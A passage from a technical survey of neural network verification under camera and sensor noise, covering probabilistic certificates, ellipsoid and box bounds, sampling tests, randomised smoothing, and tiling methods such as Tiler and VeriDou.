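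Engineers can often specify or measure the physical parameters in a perturbation formula. A camera team may be able to promise that exposure error will stay below 10% or that the mount will hold the camera's angle to within half a degree. It would struggle to promise that no pixel will be wrong by more than 8 levels, because that depends on the scene. Physical parameters are therefore better suited than pixel limits to the kind of contract that Cheng and colleagues proposed between sensor designers and network designers.

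The approach works best for disturbances that a few numbers can describe, including blur, exposure errors, camera motion and constant sensor bias. Fog and glare have no short formula, so researchers model them with learned image generators, which introduce their own errors. Shot noise and read noise give every pixel its own random error, so an exact description needs at least one parameter per pixel, and none of these parameters has a natural upper limit.

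## The case for treating noise as random

Nobody chooses the errors in a sensor reading, and a pattern that would fool a network may be so unlikely that no camera ever produces it. Some researchers therefore want to bound how often noise makes a network fail, instead of proving that it never can. *Data-Driven Certification of Neural Networks with Random Input Noise* (2020) argues that random uncertainty often models reality more accurately than worst-case uncertainty. According to *Certifying Neural Network Robustness to Random Input Noise from Samples* (2020), requiring robustness to every possible input is often too strict when inputs are random.

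Shot noise and read noise have no upper limit, so a classifier usually cannot keep the same label under every possible error. A perturbation set that included all such errors would contain every image, and no useful classifier gives all images the same label.

### From all inputs to most inputs

A worst-case verifier tries to prove that the property P holds for every input in the set C. The probabilistic version of the claim is

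Pr[P(f(X)) holds] ≥ 1 − δ,

where Pr stands for probability, X is the true input plus random noise, and δ is the highest failure probability the user will accept. A stated distribution for the noise takes the place of the perturbation set C. A single counterexample no longer refutes the claim, because only the total probability of all counterexamples matters.

The toy network from the first section has a margin of 5 − |x₁ + x₂|. Suppose both true readings are 0 and each has independent normal noise with a standard deviation of 1. The sum x₁ + x₂ then has a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The property fails when the sum is more than 5 away from 0, which happens about once in 2,500 pairs of readings. The claim is therefore true for δ = 0.001 and false for δ = 0.0001. The box of radius 3 still contains the counterexample (3, 3), but both readings are at least 3 too high in only about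 two pairs per million.

### Correlated noise and the ellipsoid

To describe correlated noise, one can build it from independent sources. Let u be a list of independent normal variables, each with mean 0 and variance 1, and let the sensor's noise be

n = Au

for some matrix A. The covariance matrix of n is then Σ = AAᵀ, where Aᵀ is A with its rows and columns exchanged. For example, let n₁ = u₁ and n₂ = 0.6u₁ + 0.8u₂. Both have a variance of 1, since 0.6² + 0.8² = 1, and the shared source u₁ gives them a correlation of 0.6.

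No direction of u is more likely than any other, so a natural set of likely values is a ball of radius r around zero. Multiplying by A stretches this ball into an ellipsoid that is long in the directions where errors tend to occur together. If Σ has an inverse, the ellipsoid contains every n with

nᵀΣ⁻¹n ≤ r².

The squared length of u follows a chi-squared distribution, which gives the r needed for any desired coverage. With two inputs, the noise falls outside the ellipsoid with probability e^(−r²/2), so r is 2.45 for 95% coverage and 3.03 for 99%.

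Now take a linear score with weights w. The noise changes the score by wᵀAu. Within the ball, the change is most negative when u points directly against Aᵀw, and the drop is then r times the length of Aᵀw:

r√(wᵀAAᵀw) = r√(wᵀΣw).

The square root is the standard deviation of the score, so the worst drop is r standard deviations. In the toy network, w is (1, 1), and a proof over the ellipsoid succeeds if r standard deviations of the sum total less than 5. The table shows the results for three correlations, with the standard deviation of each reading fixed at 1.

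| Correlation | Standard deviation of x₁ + x₂ | True failure rate | Upper bound from the ellipsoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.6 | 0.89 | 1 in 44 million | 1 in 6.1 million |
| 0 | 1.41 | 1 in 2,500 | 1 in 520 |
| 0.6 | 1.79 | 1 in 190 | 1 in 50 |

A box with limits on each reading would be the same in all three rows, although the failure rates differ enormously. The ellipsoid accounts for correlation, but its bound is loose because it counts all noise outside the ellipsoid as a failure, including large errors that cancel in the sum. The bound gets looser as the number of inputs grows, as the next section shows.

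*Probabilistic Verification and Reachability Analysis of Neural Networks via Semidefinite Programming* (Fazlyab, Morari and Pappas, 2019) is an early general statement of this approach. If a region contains the noisy input with probability p, and the network is safe everywhere in that region, then the network is safe with probability at least p. An ordinary worst-case proof over the ellipsoid therefore gives a probabilistic guarantee.

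To find such a proof, they describe each ReLU with input x and output y by three conditions: y ≥ 0, y ≥ x and y² = xy. The last condition means that y is either 0 or x. They also add conditions that link pairs of ReLUs. A solver then looks for a weighted combination of these conditions and the inequality for the input ellipsoid which proves that the outputs lie within a second ellipsoid. Finding the smallest such ellipsoid is a semidefinite program, a type of optimisation over matrices that standard software can solve.

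Fazlyab and colleagues tested the method on small networks with random weights, two inputs, two outputs and a single layer of 10, 30 or 50 ReLUs. They plotted the 95% output ellipsoid against 10,000 sampled outputs. The noise in the two inputs was uncorrelated, although the method accepts any invertible covariance matrix. The results illustrate the method but give no evidence that it would work for a camera image.

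### Splitting the input space by probability

Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2025), in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound*, avoid the ellipsoid's looseness by measuring the probability of the safe inputs directly. Their program, PV, splits the input space into boxes and applies linear bound propagation to each one. If the property holds throughout a box, PV adds the box's probability to a safe total. If the property fails throughout, PV adds it to an unsafe total. It splits the remaining boxes again, starting with the most probable. At every stage,

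safe total ≤ Pr[the property holds] ≤ 1 − unsafe total.

PV stops once these bounds are tight enough to answer the question, for example when the safe total reaches 1 − δ. The bounds are certain except for rounding errors, which PV does not yet account for.

Suppose the toy network's readings are independent and uniformly distributed between −3 and 3. Halving both ranges in every undecided box gives the following results.

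| Rounds of halving | Safe | Unsafe | Undecided | Probability that the property holds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0% | 50% | 50% to 100% |
| 2 | 87.5% | 0% | 12.5% | 87.5% to 100% |
| 3 | 90.6% | 0% | 9.4% | 90.6% to 100% |
| 4 | 95.3% | 0.8% | 3.9% | 95.3% to 99.2% |

The true value is 35/36, or 97.2%.

For independent inputs, the probability of a box is the product of the probabilities of its intervals, but correlated normal noise has no such simple formula. Boetius and colleagues therefore place the linear layer Au + μ in front of the network, where μ is the mean input, and split the ranges of u instead. This is the perturbation layer from the previous section with random parameters. PV can also handle unbounded noise by cutting off the far ends of each range and leaving them undecided once their probability is negligible.

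One experiment measured how often three ACAS Xu networks violate a safety property when the five inputs are uniformly distributed. An older program, ProVe_SLR, computes this rate exactly but takes hours.

| Network | PV after 10 seconds | After 1 minute | After 1 hour | Exact rate | Time for exact rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| N4,3 | 0.17% to 2.92% | 0.61% to 2.26% | 1.12% to 1.75% | 1.43% | 8 h 46 min |
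| N4,9 | 0% to 3.31% | 0% to 1.55% | 0.08% to 0.29% | 0.15% | 12 h 21 min |
| N5,8 | 0.90% to 4.13% | 1.55% to 3.10% | 1.97% to 2.57% | 2.20% | 4 h 35 min |

Another experiment, closer to sensor noise, let two of the five readings vary by up to 5% of their range around each of 25 ACAS Xu inputs. PV bounded the probability of each of the five possible pieces of advice, taking 21 seconds per problem on average. The published figure for an earlier program was 33 minutes, on better hardware.

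PV's main limitation is the number of inputs it can handle. On a benchmark that predicts income from census data, it solved problems with up to seven variables in under 30 minutes but exceeded the one-hour limit with eight. A photograph with independent noise in every pixel has far too many variables. The method could suit a long input whose errors come from a few random sources, such as a shared bias and a temperature drift, because u would then have few entries.

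### How many trials without a failure?

For images, random trials are far more practical. One draws noise from the stated distribution, adds it to the input, runs the network and counts the failures. If the network fails at least once in 1,000 times on average, the chance that N independent trials all succeed is at most 0.999ᴺ. This chance falls to 1% when

N = ln(0.01)/ln(0.999) ≈ 4,603.

4,603 trials without a failure support a failure rate below 1 in 1,000 at 99% confidence. The number of trials doesn't depend on the number of pixels, the size of the network or the correlation of the noise. The tester doesn't need a formula for the noise, because independent recordings from a real sensor can serve as the trials.

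The result involves both the failure rate under noise and a 1% risk that a network whose failure rate is too high passes by luck. PV's bounds do not carry that risk.

A good enough network can also fail the test. With independent noise, the toy network fails once in 2,500 readings, but it would have only about a 15% chance of getting through 4,603 trials without a failure. Allowing one failure requires about 6,600 trials and raises the chance of passing to about 25%. Testing for a lower failure rate takes proportionally more trials, about 4.6 million for a rate of 1 in a million.

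Mu and Lim (2025), in *Get Global Guarantees*, extend such tests from one input to a whole test set. They define "tower robustness" as the probability that a network correctly classifies a random point in the ball around a random image. For each test image, they draw points uniformly from the L-infinity ball and use an exact binomial test to decide whether the network misclassifies at most a share κ of the ball. If α is the error rate of these tests and s is the probability that an image passes, which they estimate from the test set, tower robustness is at least

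(1 − κ)(s − α)/(1 + α).

With κ and α both at 0.1, even a network that passes on every image gets a lower bound of 74%. With both at 0.01, the bound rises to 97%.

On CIFAR-10 with a radius of 8/255, a network whose training balanced average and worst-case performance had the best lower bound, at just over 90.6%. A network trained on adversarial examples was next, at slightly above 80%. A network trained for worst-case certification had one of the lowest bounds. The choice between a guarantee for random noise and one for the worst case can therefore change which network looks best.

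Sensor noise is not uniform within a box, but the same tests work for any distribution we can sample from. Tower robustness is an average, so a value of 99% could mean that every image fails 1% of the time, or that one image in 100 always fails.

### Guarantees for a whole picture

A segmentation network labels every pixel, for example as road or pedestrian, and separate guarantees for each pixel combine poorly into one for the whole image. If each of 100,000 pixels may be mislabeled with a probability of 1 in 1,000, adding up these probabilities gives no useful guarantee that every label is right.

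Hashemi, Sasaki and colleagues, in *Scaling Data-Driven Probabilistic Robustness Analysis for Semantic Segmentation Neural Networks*, address this with conformal inference, a way to predict the range of new results from earlier ones. One gives each of m random trials a single score for the whole output, such as the largest deviation at any pixel. One then sorts the scores and takes the ℓ-th smallest as a limit. With a confidence of

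1 − B(1 − ε),

a new trial from the same distribution stays within the limit with a probability above 1 − ε. B is the cumulative beta distribution with parameters ℓ and m + 1 − ℓ. If the limit is the largest score, so that ℓ = m, then B(1 − ε) is simply (1 − ε)ᵐ. This is the calculation from the failure-free trials, and for ε = 0.001 and 99% confidence it again gives 4,603.

Used alone, this approach produces a separate interval for each output, and the box these intervals form can be very loose. The 2025 conference version therefore trains a small surrogate model of the segmentation network. A conventional verifier bounds the surrogate's outputs, and conformal inference bounds the difference between the surrogate and the real network. This gives tighter results if the surrogate is accurate, but training it becomes difficult when many pixels can change, and the verifier can run out of time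 or memory.

Hashemi, Sasaki and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Robustness Analysis in High Dimensional Space*, replace the trained surrogate with a "clipping block". They sample the network's outputs, build a convex shape around them, and move any new output that falls outside the shape back to it. Conformal inference then bounds how far the output moves. The method needs no extra training and allows changes to the whole image.

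### Random samples inside a worst-case verifier

*Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-based Perturbation Analysis for Neural Network Verification* (Marzari, Cicalese and Farinelli, 2025) describes PT-LiRPA, which uses random samples for a different purpose. Its perturbation set is still an L-infinity ball, and its strongest claim covers every input in the ball. The probability refers to the risk that the proof is wrong, not to how a sensor behaves.

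PT-LiRPA runs random points from the ball through the network and records the lowest and highest input to each ReLU. It uses these values in place of computed ranges, which become too wide in deep networks. In a small worked example where the network's true minimum is −33, ordinary linear bounds give −42 and PT-LiRPA gives −34.9.

A sampled range can miss the true extremes, so the resulting bounds may be wrong for some inputs. The formula for failure-free trials also limits the share of the ball for which a sampled range is wrong, but it still allows exceptions. To cover the whole ball, Marzari and colleagues widen each range by an amount they estimate from the gaps between the most extreme samples. The estimate uses extreme value theory and assumes that the values near the end of the range follow a certain pattern. Their tables list a confidence of at least 99%, but in the text they describe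 giving up only 0.01%.

The gains were largest on problems that α,β-CROWN could not finish. On 24 TinyImageNet problems, adding PT-LiRPA raised proofs from 15 to 21 and cut the total time from 1,430 to 426 seconds. On 72 problems about uneven brightness across an image, proofs rose from 69 to 71 and the time fell from 1,554 to 409 seconds. On two easier benchmarks, the answers stayed the same, while the time fell from 26 to 16 seconds on one and rose from 90 to 92 seconds on the other. In a separate test of seven networks with ten images each, PT-LiRPA certified average radii 1.6 to 3.6 times as large as those of CROWN, an early form of linear bound propagation.

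Marzari and colleagues also compared PT-LiRPA's output ranges with the exact ones for one image and one handwritten-digit network, and the PT-LiRPA ranges contained the exact ranges for all ten outputs. Large images call for more caution because, as with the linear score in an earlier section, random points in a box with many dimensions fall far short of the extremes of a weighted sum. For a ReLU that adds 3,072 inputs with equal weights, the highest of 350,000 samples, as used in these experiments, typically gets only about 5% of the way from the centre to the true maximum. The correction has to supply the other 95%, and samples so close to the centre give little information about the edge. This should matter less in the brightness benchmark, which has only 16 parameters, than in TinyImageNet, which has 9,408 inputs.

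### What randomised smoothing guarantees

In randomised smoothing, which Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter introduced for classifiers in 2019, the developer adds noise to the input on purpose. The smoothed classifier runs the original one on many noisy copies of an input and returns the most frequent answer. The method is easy to mistake for a guarantee about sensors because it also uses Gaussian noise.

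Suppose the added noise has standard deviation σ in every element, and the original classifier gives the same answer for a share p of the noisy copies, with p above one half. The smoothed classifier then keeps that answer for every input within an L2 distance of

σΦ⁻¹(p),

where Φ⁻¹(p) is the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability p. With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.99, the radius is about 0.58 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. The reason is that a small change to the input moves the cloud of noisy copies only slightly, so the new cloud largely overlaps the old one and the majority cannot change.

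This is a worst-case guarantee, so it holds even if an attacker chooses the change. It is probabilistic only because the developer has to estimate p from a sample. The guarantee applies to the smoothed classifier, not the original network, and it covers an L2 ball rather than the errors of a particular sensor. Noise with a standard deviation of 10 levels in each of 3,072 elements has an L2 length of about 2.2, well outside a radius of 0.58.

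The share p is the original network's success rate under independent Gaussian noise with the same variance at every pixel. It would apply to a camera only if the camera's noise had that distribution, and noise in processed photographs does not have it.

### Rare values, repeated errors and attackers

Most objections to probabilistic guarantees concern the assumed distribution. Rare, large errors are a particular problem because real camera noise produces them more often than a normal distribution does. Fazlyab and colleagues offer a cautious alternative that holds for any distribution with a given mean and covariance. With n inputs and coverage p, it sets r² to n/(1 − p). For two inputs and 95% coverage, r rises from 2.45 to 6.32. In the toy network with independent noise, the upper bound on the failure rate rises from 0.19% to 16%. The resulting guarantee is too weak for most uses.

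Sampling real noise requires no formula, but a sample of a few thousand gives little information about events that occur once in a million. Such events can matter in a system that runs continuously. At 30 frames per second, a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 means one wrong frame every 33 seconds on average. Showing with 99% confidence that the rate is below one wrong frame in 1,000 hours would take about 500 million trials without a failure.

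The formulas for trials and for conformal inference also assume independent draws, but a camera's fixed pattern is the same in every frame. Suppose a network misreads a certain scene under one in 1,000 fixed patterns. It will misread that scene in every frame from one camera in 1,000 and in no frame from the others. A test of 4,603 frames from one camera contains only one draw of the pattern, so it provides almost no evidence about other cameras.

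Safeguards that combine several frames also offer less protection when errors repeat. If each frame fails independently at a rate of 1 in 1,000, a majority vote over three frames fails about three times in a million, but the vote still fails once in 1,000 if all three frames share the error. A sound analysis requires sampling the fixed pattern once per camera and the changing noise once per frame, and stating whether the failure rate is per camera or per frame.

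Attackers choose their inputs rather than drawing them from the noise distribution. If a network fails on one noise pattern in a million, an attacker who can change the pixels will look for that pattern. The segmentation guarantees have the same limit. Hashemi and colleagues describe the altered images as adversarial examples, but their proof covers images drawn at random from the perturbation set. Where tampering is a realistic threat, a system needs a worst-case proof against it, even if a probabilistic guarantee covers its sensor noise.

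## Can a box cover real noise and still be provable?

A proof over a box is of little use if the sensor's noise often falls outside the box, but a box wide enough to hold the noise may be too wide for a proof to succeed. For a linear score, we can calculate exactly how much a box adds to the noise it covers.

### One score, three bounds

Suppose a score is a weighted sum of the 3,072 inputs of a 32-by-32 colour image, and the weights all have the same magnitude but may differ in sign. If each input has independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, the noise in the score has standard deviation s, equal to σ times the L2 norm of the weights.

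The score's noise is also Gaussian, so in 99% of images it lowers the score by less than 2.33s, where s is the standard deviation of that noise. This is the exact 99% limit, so a valid proof can't give a smaller one.

The 99% ellipsoid is an L2 ball because the noise is independent and has the same standard deviation, σ, in every input. The squared length of the noise averages 3,072σ² and stays below 3,257σ² with 99% probability, so the ball has a radius of about 57σ. The worst drop inside it is 57s, which occurs only if noise of that full length points directly against the weights. The chance of a drop that large is below 1 in 10⁷⁰⁰.

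To contain all 3,072 elements of the noise with 99% probability, the box needs a radius of about 4.65σ. A single element stays within 2.58σ in 99% of images, but about 31 of the 3,072 would exceed that limit in a typical image. The larger radius is needed because each element can fall outside the box in only about one in 300,000 images. As before, the worst drop is the radius times the L1 norm of the weights. If the weights are equal in size, the L1 norm is √3072, or 55.4, times the L2 norm, so the worst drop is about 258s.

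For a given margin, the box can therefore prove the score safe only if the noise is about 111 times weaker than the noise that would make the score unsafe in one image out of 100.

Most of this loss comes from the factor 55.4. The radius rises to only 7.3σ even if just one image in a billion may fall outside the box. Increasing the image size adds much more to the loss. The competition's VGGNet16 benchmark uses images with 150,528 values, for which the radius is 5.4σ but the worst drop is about 2,100s, while the true 99% figure is still 2.33s.

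Equal weights are the worst case for the box. If only k weights are nonzero and they are equal in size, the factor is √k. When k is below about 150, the box gives a better bound than the ellipsoid, because the ellipsoid allows all the noise to fall on those few inputs. With only five inputs in total, as in ACAS Xu, the box gives a bound of 6.9s and the ellipsoid 3.9s. The objection to boxes applies mainly to images.

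### When pixels err together

Now give every pair of elements a correlation of 0.1 and keep the spread of each at σ. A flickering lamp or an unstable voltage in the camera could have roughly this effect. The variance of the score becomes

σ²[0.9(w₁² + … + wₙ²) + 0.1(w₁ + … + wₙ)²].

If all the weights share a sign, the square of their sum is 3,072 times the sum of their squares. The variance then grows by a factor of 308.1, and the random drop grows by the square root of that factor, about 17.6. If the weights sum to zero, as in a filter that compares neighbouring pixels, the second term is zero and the random drop shrinks by about 5%.

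| Noise and weights | 99% of random drops stay below | Worst drop in 99% ellipsoid | Worst drop in box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent noise | 2.33s | 57s | 258s |
| Correlation 0.1, weights share a sign | 41s | 1,002s | 258s |
| Correlation 0.1, weights sum to zero | 2.2s | 54s | 258s |

The box is the same in every row. Its radius depends on the spread of each element, and correlation never lowers the probability that all the elements of Gaussian noise stay inside. Redesigning the score to cancel shared errors would make it about 18 times less sensitive to this noise but would not change the box's bound.

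The ellipsoid distinguishes the cases, but when the weights share a sign, its bound is almost four times worse than the box's. A better set splits each element's noise into a number common to all elements and an independent part, with the common number limited to an interval and the independent parts to a ball. If each limit has a 99.5% chance of holding, the worst drop is about 104s when the weights share a sign and 54s when they sum to zero. This again uses a perturbation layer, with one parameter for the whole frame.

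Correlation from demosaicing matters less because it extends across only a few pixels. If it came from averaging over 3-by-3 patches, the random drop would grow at most threefold within one colour, regardless of image size.

### Brightness and edges

An offset of 10% of full scale changes every 8-bit value by 25.5 levels, so an L-infinity ball needs a radius of 25.5/255 to contain it. If the weights of a linear score all share a sign, the offset is the worst point in that box, and verifying the whole box is no stricter than verifying the offset alone. The offset has no effect on the score if the weights sum to zero, but the box still allows as large a drop as it would if weights of the same sizes shared a sign. A 10% exposure error is smaller after gamma encoding but still changes bright areas by about 11 levels.

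Covering a shifted edge requires a much larger radius. Suppose a row of pixels reads 0, 0, 0, 255, 255, 255 and the edge moves one pixel to the right. The row becomes 0, 0, 0, 0, 255, 255. One pixel has changed by the full range, so the ball must have a radius of 1 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is large enough to contain every possible image. An edge between grey levels 50 and 200 would require a radius of 150/255.

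Two images with different labels cannot both be proved robust at a radius of 0.5, because a uniform mid-grey image lies within that distance of every image and a classifier cannot give it two labels. If the phone noise from the earlier measurements were Gaussian, the iPhone 7's spread of 9.6 levels would require a radius of 45 levels. The Google Pixel's spread of 31.8 levels would require 148, which exceeds the 0.5 limit. The real noise has more extreme values than a Gaussian, so these radii are probably too small.

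A box with unequal widths avoids part of the problem. For a vertical edge in a 32-by-32 colour image, only 96 of the 3,072 elements need the full range. The box still contains impossible images, such as ragged edges in which each row has moved separately, but far fewer than a ball of radius 1 does.

### How large a box can verifiers handle?

The competition's benchmark on certified training gives a good idea of the current limit. Its standard network, CNN-7, is the narrower of the two CIFAR-10 classifiers from the first section, with a certified accuracy of 66.04% at 2/255. Ladner and colleagues report only 35.49% for the version trained for 8/255, which classifies just 57.19% of the unaltered images correctly. The verifier left 1.34% of the images undecided, so even a perfect verifier could not raise that network's certified accuracy above 36.83%.

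Other recent training methods give much the same result. AD-CERT, from *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026), trains a network using interval bounds while also teaching it to imitate the output probabilities of a "teacher", a network trained on adversarial examples. CC-Dist, from *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026), has the new network imitate the teacher's internal features instead. The table gives percentages for CIFAR-10.

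| Method | Ordinary accuracy, 2/255 | Certified, 2/255 | Ordinary accuracy, 8/255 | Certified, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition CNN-7 | 83.54 | 66.04 | 57.19 | 35.49 |
| AD-CERT | 79.21 | 65.08 | 53.69 | 35.84 |
| CC-Dist, mean of six runs | 81.59 | 64.43 | 55.18 | 35.05 |
| SortNet | 67.72 | 56.94 | 54.84 | 40.39 |

SortNet, the exception at 8/255, uses an architecture in which no output can change by more than the largest change to any input. If the winning score leads by more than twice the radius, that is enough to prove that no perturbation within the radius can change the prediction. *Raising the Bar for Certified Adversarial Robustness with Diffusion Models* (2023) raised SortNet's certified accuracy to 41.78% by adding synthetic images to its training data. De Palma suspects that ReLU networks may have a fundamental limitation at this radius.

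*Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* concludes that progress at larger radii has stalled. At 8/255, carefully tuned training with intervals alone reached 35.35%, while the newer MTL-IBP method, which was also used to train the competition's networks, reached 35.27%. The study also found that researchers commonly tune their training settings on the test images, which inflates the reported figures, so differences of a point or less between the rows mean little.

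Larger images are harder. On TinyImageNet, whose images are 64 by 64 pixels, the best result in that study was 30.67% at a radius of only 1/255. On ImageNet reduced to the same image size, CC-Dist reached 14.12% at the same radius.

Networks that are easy to certify also lose a lot of ordinary accuracy. De Palma's teacher for 8/255 classified 78.16% of the unaltered images correctly and 41.62% under a standard set of attacks. The verifier could not prove it robust on any of the first 500 test images. The student was provably robust on 35.8% of those images, but its ordinary accuracy was 55.13%, 23 points below the teacher's. Its accuracy under attack was also slightly lower.

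The record is far higher when no proof is required. According to *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), the best network on CIFAR-10 resists attack on 74% of images after training on 300 million generated ones. More data also helps certified networks, but slowly. Doubling the training set adds about 5% to certified accuracy for networks that limit how fast their outputs can change.

### How much noise the proofs cover

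A box of radius 2/255 contains independent Gaussian noise with 99% probability if the noise's standard deviation is at most 0.43 pixel levels, and at 8/255 the limit is 1.72. An L2 ball can cover the same kind of noise, and *LipNeXt* (2026) compares networks certified for such balls on CIFAR-10. The table's L2 result at 36/255 comes from *Raising the Bar*. The other two L2 results are for AOL, an older network, and come from the *LipNeXt* comparison.

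| Set | Radius | Largest noise spread covered, in levels | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box | 2/255 | 0.43 | 66.04% |
| L2 ball | 36/255 | 0.63 | at least 69.05% |
| L2 ball | 72/255 | 1.26 | at least 56.4% |
| Box | 8/255 | 1.72 | 41.78% |
| L2 ball | 108/255 | 1.89 | at least 49.0% |

For independent noise, the L2 ball of radius 36/255 covers more than the box of radius 2/255 and has a higher certified accuracy. The same is true of the L2 ball of radius 108/255 and the box of radius 8/255. The L2 ball of radius 36/255 also contains every possible rounding error, since 3,072 errors of half a level have a combined L2 length of 27.7 levels. But it is poorly suited to shared errors. A uniform offset of one level has an L2 length of 55 levels, so it lies outside that ball but inside the box of radius 2/255.

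In the earlier example of a well-lit sensor, the noise after gamma encoding had a spread of 1.2 to 1.5 levels. A box covering that noise needs a radius of roughly 5 to 8 levels, which is within the range of the published results. But the developer would have to accept a classifier that misclassifies almost half of the unaltered images and has a proof for about two images in five. In dim light, where the spread is 12 levels, the radius would be about 56 levels, far larger than in any of these results.

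### MetaRoom

MetaRoom, a benchmark for robots that recognise objects indoors, uses a pixel box to enclose the effects of small camera movements. Its designers start from a dense cloud of measured points in a room and compute what a camera would see from slightly different positions. The lowest and highest values each pixel takes during the movement define its interval. The verifier has to prove that a network with four or six convolutional layers assigns the same one of 20 labels to every image in the box.

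The movements are tiny. Ladner and colleagues give 10⁻⁵ metres along one axis and 2.5 × 10⁻⁴ degrees around another as examples. The distance is about a tenth of the thickness of a sheet of paper. If the image's 56 columns span 60 degrees, the rotation shifts the picture by about 1/4,000 of a pixel. No robot can hold its camera that still, so one such proof has no practical value by itself.

Movements larger than these radii may still be verifiable, because the benchmark simplifies the original research problem. *Robustness Verification for Perception Models against Camera Motion Perturbations* divides the movement into many small parts and bounds the pixels with linear functions. The benchmark keeps only plain intervals, which don't capture how the pixels change together.

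Smoothing works over much larger distances. *Robustness Certification of Visual Perception Models via Camera Motion Smoothing*, which introduced the MetaRoom dataset, applies randomised smoothing to camera positions instead of pixels. It reports a certified accuracy of 81.7% for movements of up to 10 centimetres forwards or backwards, 10,000 times the distance in the benchmark. But according to the later work on deterministic proofs, some of these probabilistic certificates will be false.

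### Covering the world with small boxes

Defenders of the box can answer MetaRoom well by using many small boxes instead of one large one. Ten thousand intervals of movement, each extending 10⁻⁵ metres either side of its centre, cover the whole range of 10 centimetres in both directions. A brightness offset of up to 25.5 levels either way needs only 26 boxes with a radius of one level. Each box contains some impossible images, but they are all close to possible ones.

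Yang and Rinard (2019), in *Correctness Verification of Neural Networks*, turned this into a general method called Tiler. They describe the world by a few state variables and divide the range of those variables into tiles. For each tile, they build a pixel box that contains every image the camera could take, then bound the network's output over that box. Comparing these bounds with the known range of correct answers for the tile gives an upper limit on the network's error.

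Their example is a simulated road with painted lines. A network looks at a 32-by-32 greyscale image and estimates the camera's sideways position and viewing angle. If one unit of length is about 5 centimetres, as they suggest, the position varies by up to 2 metres and the angle by up to 60 degrees in either direction. Tiles of 0.1 units by 0.1 degrees required 960,000 boxes, with four optimisation problems for each. The work took about 15 hours on 40 processors.

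The proven limit on the network's position error was 12.66 units (63 centimetres) overall and 2.65 units (13 centimetres) for 99% of the tiled area. Sampling found an error of 9.12 units, so the overall limit was at most 39% too high. For the angle, the proven limit was 7.13 degrees and the largest error found was 4.08 degrees.

Tiler's proven error limits are higher than they need to be for two reasons. The correct answer varies within a tile, so even a perfect network would seem to have an error as large as the tile. The pixel box also contains images that no camera position in the tile produces. In 99% of the area, the gap between the proven limit and the largest sampled error was below 1.41 units, or 7 centimetres. The tiles were only 0.1 units wide, so the first effect is small and the boxes probably account for most of the gap. Smaller tiles narrowed it further.

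The best tile size also depends on total computing time, which was lowest at 0.2 units. Smaller tiles took longer because there were more of them, and larger tiles took longer because each wider box was harder to verify.

Each new state variable multiplies the number of boxes to verify, and with it the computing time. Dividing a third variable, such as camera height, into 100 steps would turn 15 hours into about two months on the same 40 processors. A fourth, divided the same way, would bring the time to 17 years. Faster verifiers help, but the number of boxes still multiplies. Yang and Rinard expect the method to suit problems with few state variables and a camera that can be modeled precisely.

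Tiling also doesn't help with shot noise or read noise. Tiler can include them, because its camera model may assign a set of images to each state, so one can widen every pixel's interval to cover the noise. But smaller tiles don't reduce that extra width, and dividing the noise itself into tiles is as impractical as splitting every input of an image. Tiling is a convincing answer for brightness and camera motion, but it doesn't reduce the loss calculated for random noise at the start of this section.

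### How to settle the question for one sensor

For a particular camera, an engineer can measure the required box directly by photographing a fixed scene about 1,000 times, processing every frame in the same way as the network's inputs, and recording the largest error in each frame. The radius is the 99th percentile of these largest errors. This method needs no assumption about correlation or the shape of the distribution, but the test has to include the darkest scenes, the highest gain and several copies of the sensor. The average of the frames serves as a reference image for measuring noise that changes between frames. Fixed patterns need a separate calibration because averaging doesn't remove them.

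The engineer next runs a verifier with that radius, or with a separate interval for each element, and counts the test images on which it can prove the network robust. The engineer then tests the same network on recorded noise. If the verifier succeeds on 90% of the images and the network handles recorded noise on 92%, the box is good enough and worth keeping for its simplicity. If the figures are 40% and 92%, either the box is too coarse or the network has failures too rare to appear in the recordings.

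The verifier's counterexamples help tell these apart. For each one, one can compute nᵀΣ⁻¹n, the squared distance of its error n from zero under the measured covariance Σ, and compare it with the same quantity for recorded noise. If the counterexample's distance is far larger than any in the recordings, that suggests the box is the problem, and a set that follows the sensor's correlations is worth the extra work. If it falls within the recorded range, the counterexample is worth examining more closely, because the sensor might produce something like it.

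## Does robustness to small pixel changes carry over to realistic disturbances?

Blur, haze and exposure errors often lie outside any pixel box that a verifier can handle, so a certificate over the box doesn't guarantee robustness to them, though it might still be evidence of it. Defenders of the box, such as Mangal and colleagues, expect a network that resists small pixel changes to do better against other disturbances too. Sceptics expect resistance to small pixel changes to be a poor predictor of robustness to other disturbances, so engineers would have to check each disturbance separately.

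A linear score shows why both predictions are plausible. The L1 norm of its weights limits how much any disturbance of a given L-infinity size can lower the score, so training that reduces this norm relative to the margin raises the guaranteed tolerance for every disturbance. But this guarantee is only a minimum. As in the earlier brightness example, a uniform shift has no effect on a score whose weights sum to zero, yet it can change the decision of another score with the same box radius.

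### Blur and pixel noise in one proof

The sceptics can point to results from VeriDou, a tool that varies a blur kernel and individual pixels at the same time. *Verifying Neural Network Robustness with Dual Perturbations* (Duong, Nguyen and colleagues, CVPR 2026) defines the disturbed image as x₀ ∗ K + e, where x₀ is the original image, K is the kernel and e holds a separate error for each pixel. VeriDou starts from the identity kernel and lets each weight vary within its own interval, whereas Brückner and Lomuscio's method interpolates between fixed kernels, so all the weights change together. VeriDou's disturbed image is linear in both the weights and the pixel errors, so a single linear layer can produce it.

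Duong and colleagues built 14,340 problems from five networks with 270,000 to 3.8 million parameters. The kernels were 5, 7 or 9 pixels across and represented motion blur at fixed angles, motion blur over ranges of angles, or random filters. The pixel radius was 0.04, about 10 grey levels, and the verifiers had 30 seconds per problem. In their main comparison, Duong and colleagues counted only counterexamples that scored at most 0.4 on LPIPS, a learned measure of how different two images look to people.

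Pixel noise alone produced counterexamples for 0% to 20% of the problems, depending on the network. The combined set produced counterexamples for 65% to 99% of the problems on four networks and 24% on the fifth. The two middle columns of the table come from a separate experiment that limited each kernel change to 0.1.

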